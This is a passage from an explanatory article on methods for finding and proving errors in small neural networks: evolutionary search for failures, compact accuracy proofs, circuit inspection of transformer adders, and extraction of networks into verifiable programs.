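score(x) = fail(x) / (distance from x to the nearest solved problem)

where fail(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets it right.

The search collected 1,000 failures when it could change only the whole numbers in simple formulas. The network could integrate 2x⁴² + 21 but not 2x⁴² + 22. For the integral of the constant −136, it gave a long formula that simplifies to −128x instead of −136x. Welleck and colleagues also tested some patterns by hand. For problems of the form a · cos(bx), with a and b up to 100, the network's first answer was wrong 28% of the time.

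Errors this common are easy to find once someone thinks of the pattern, since ten random problems of that form would include at least one failure 96% of the time. The standard test sets contained few examples of any one pattern, so they missed these errors. The search is therefore useful mainly for suggesting patterns to test.

The network also made errors on sums of problems it could solve separately. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, but when the researchers added two validation problems that the network had solved, its first answer was wrong 15% of the time. When they added four, it was wrong 79% of the time, although they had kept the individual problems short so that the sums stayed within the range of lengths used in training.

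Some failures in the archive are less damaging than others because the problem has no answer in terms of standard functions, as with integrating powers of the form xˣ, or needs functions that never appeared in training.

This kind of search would struggle with very rare errors. Every problem that the network solves gets a score of 0, so the score can't guide the search until it has found a failure. If an adder failed only on the longest carry runs, random changes to ordinary sums would be nearly as unlikely to find the failures as random sampling. The network's confidence may not help either. On problems with simple exponentials, the integrator gave its first answer an average probability of 94% when none of its 500 best answers was right, and 92% when at least one was.

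### Proving a minimum accuracy

A proof has to cover inputs nobody has tried. Gross and colleagues looked for proofs about their transformers, which pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They estimate that running one of these networks on all 16.8 million possible sequences takes about 140 trillion (2⁴⁷) arithmetic operations. To find proofs that take fewer operations, they first worked out how the networks compute the answer.

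Each network has one layer with one attention head, which copies whatever it attends to into the output. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is one smaller. In the sequence 12, 31, 50, 7, nearly all the attention goes to 50. The hardest sequences are those like 49, 49, 50, 49, in which 50 gets only about 53% of the attention and the three 49s share the rest.

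The output of an attention head is a weighted average, so a mixture of distracting numbers does no more harm than the worst of them would alone. The researchers used this idea to prove that the network is right on a sequence if it is right on every simpler sequence of a certain kind made from the same numbers. These simpler sequences contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (which matters because the network answers from that position) and one other. For 12, 31, 50, 7, they include 12, 12, 50, 7 and 31, 31, 50, 7.

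This leaves at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations of numbers, with a few variants of each. The proof also assumes the least favourable order for each combination instead of trying every order. It needs only 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than running every sequence, but it guarantees a lower accuracy:

| Proof, for four numbers | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
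| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check pairs, with averages handled separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without that step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Check pairs, with the cheapest approximations | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

### Why shorter proofs guarantee less

The networks are the same in every row of the table. The guarantee falls because a shorter proof tracks less and has to assume the worst about the rest. For example, if the worst order of some combination fails, the proof counts every order of that combination as wrong.

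The shortest proofs avoid listing combinations of three numbers by handling parts of the network separately. Suppose two parts, f and g, each add to the right answer's lead over a wrong one, and both depend on a number y. Then

minimum of (f + g) ≥ minimum of f + minimum of g

Suppose f is 5 and g is −2 when y = 1, while f is 1 and g is 3 when y = 2. The true lead is 3 or 4, so the network is right both times. But the proof adds the minimum of f, which is 1, to the minimum of g, which is −2, even though the two never occur together. The sum is −1, so the proof can't show that the network is right. The researchers partly fixed this by moving the average effect of y from g into f, which raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

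Small irregularities in the weights cause a similar problem. A proof can't simply ignore the weaker patterns in the attention scores, even though the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. The scores come from multiplying four matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They consider this the main obstacle to short proofs.

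A guarantee of 95.3% still allows about 787,000 wrong answers. A random test gives a much tighter limit. Eight errors in 10,000 tests, which is typical for these networks, would put the error rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. Unlike the random test, the proof carries no risk of an unlucky sample, and it grows slowly with the length of the input. For sequences of 20 numbers, which are far too numerous to run one by one, the three-number proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. But neither the proof nor the random test rules out rare errors.

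### Looking inside the network for inputs to test

Knowing how a network works can also help a tester who doesn't attempt a proof. In the networks that pick the largest number, the copying step was reliable only for numbers of about 7 or more. The 2,401 sequences with no number above 6 are therefore worth testing, though only about one in 7,000 random sequences is among them. These sequences can't account for all the errors, since each network made about 13,000 on average.

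Quirke and Barez predicted in this way that their one-layer adder would fail on 445 + 555, then confirmed it by experiment. They sorted sums by what each column requires: adding two digits, using a carry from the next column, or passing on a carry from further away. They also replaced the output of each attention head with its average to see on which sums the loss rose. On sums that needed no carry, replacing one head's output raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, so that head adds the digits of the current column. Replacing the output of either of the other two heads raised the loss only to 0.08, so those heads detect carries.

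Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, applied the same approach to 46 networks, nearly all of them with two or more layers. From the accurate ones, they worked out a way of adding that produces the leading digit first. Each column gets the value 1 if it generates a carry, 0 if it stops one, and U, for uncertain, if its digits sum to 9. The network then combines the values from left to right:

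combine(X, Y) = Y if X is U, and X otherwise

For 555 + 448, the columns give U, U and 1. The first two combine to U, and U combined with 1 gives 1, so the answer begins with 1, which matches the correct sum of 1,003.

The researchers also looked for the types of question that early networks got wrong, and changed 60% of the training data to include more of them. For addition, these were questions with long runs of carries. For subtraction, they were questions with long runs of borrows, negative answers, or a number subtracted from itself. An early network answered the last type with −000000 instead of +000000. An ordinary random test would probably have missed this error, because two random six-digit numbers are equal in only one of every million pairs.

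They then tested each network on a million questions:

| Network | Wrong answers per million |
|---|---|
| One-layer adder, 5 digits | 12,621 |
| Two-layer adders, 5 to 13 digits | 0 to 3 |
| Two-layer adder, 14 digits | 199 |
| Two-layer adder, 15 digits | 10 |
| Seven subtraction-only networks, 5 to 12 digits | 1 to 6,672 |

Of the 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten errors. Chance still mattered a great deal for subtraction. Two six-digit networks that differed only in their random seed made 2 and 3,889 errors.

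### How complete is a circuit?

The part of a network that does a particular task is called a circuit. An automated search found all the parts needed for the method above in all 27 accurate networks that could add. Some of these networks still made one or more errors per million, so finding the right circuit doesn't show that a network is exactly correct.

The map of a circuit can also leave out parts that matter. Quirke and colleagues mapped 48 of the 152 components in a five-digit adder, then replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. The network retained 94% of its original accuracy on addition, but it retained none when they kept a random set of 48 components instead. In a network that both adds and subtracts six-digit numbers, however, keeping only the mapped components preserved just about half of the accuracy on subtractions with positive answers and about 37% on those with negative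 answers.

The missing parts were attention heads that can compensate for one another. The search overlooked them because switching off any one changed almost nothing. Restoring about ten components brought subtraction back to at least 94%. An error in such an overlooked part would not appear in the circuit, so circuits are more useful for choosing what to test than for deciding when to stop testing.

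### Turning the network into a program

A short program is much easier to check than a table of weights. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an automatic method that converts small recurrent networks into Python. It first looks for the smallest network that makes no errors on a test of 65,536 examples. It then simplifies the weights, groups the network's internal states into clusters, and searches for short formulas that describe how the clusters change.

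For binary addition, the states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry. The formulas were those of binary long addition.

The researchers translated the resulting program into Dafny, a language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that it correctly adds every pair of ten-bit numbers. There are only about a million such pairs, so running the program on all of them would also have shown whether it was correct. The proof is more useful as a model for proofs about longer numbers, since the program repeats the same step in every column.

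The proof covers only the program. The network's states could still drift away from the cluster centres on some untested input. One solution is to use the program instead of the network.

The method produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, although the networks made no test errors on any of them. It failed on addition in bases 3 to 7. Sometimes the clusters were slightly blurred, which put a few wrong entries in the table of state changes, so no short formula fitted. On other tasks, such as reporting the most common number so far, the networks stored information as continuous quantities and had no clusters. A failed extraction therefore doesn't show that the network is wrong.

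### Cost and scale

| Method | What it can establish | Cost | Largest uses described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton extraction | Individual wrong answers, if the intended rule is known | Seconds to minutes, but much more for irregular networks | Two-layer recurrent networks with up to 500 units per layer |
| Evolutionary search | Individual wrong answers, if a program can check them | Many runs of the network and a check of each answer | A six-layer transformer that integrates formulas |
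| Compact proof | A minimum average accuracy over the whole domain | 2²¹ to 2²⁵ operations for four numbers, after detailed human analysis | One-layer transformers that read up to 20 numbers |
| Circuit inspection | Types of input that are likely to fail | Human analysis with some automated search | Accurate adders of up to 13 digits, with about 10 million parameters |
| Program extraction | A program that people can prove correct | Training many small networks, then an automatic search | 32 tasks on lists of 10 or 20 items |

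Evolutionary search needs only a network's answers and a way to check them, so it can run on a model of any size. The other methods need access to the weights or internal states, which are harder to interpret in larger networks. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) identified the neurons that handle carries in small transformers and found suggestive evidence of the same arrangement in three seven-billion-parameter language models. But Quirke and colleagues don't claim that their circuits exist in large language models. They cite 2025 research which found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining memorised results with rough estimates of the size of the answer. A test designed around carry runs might miss the errors of a model that adds this way.
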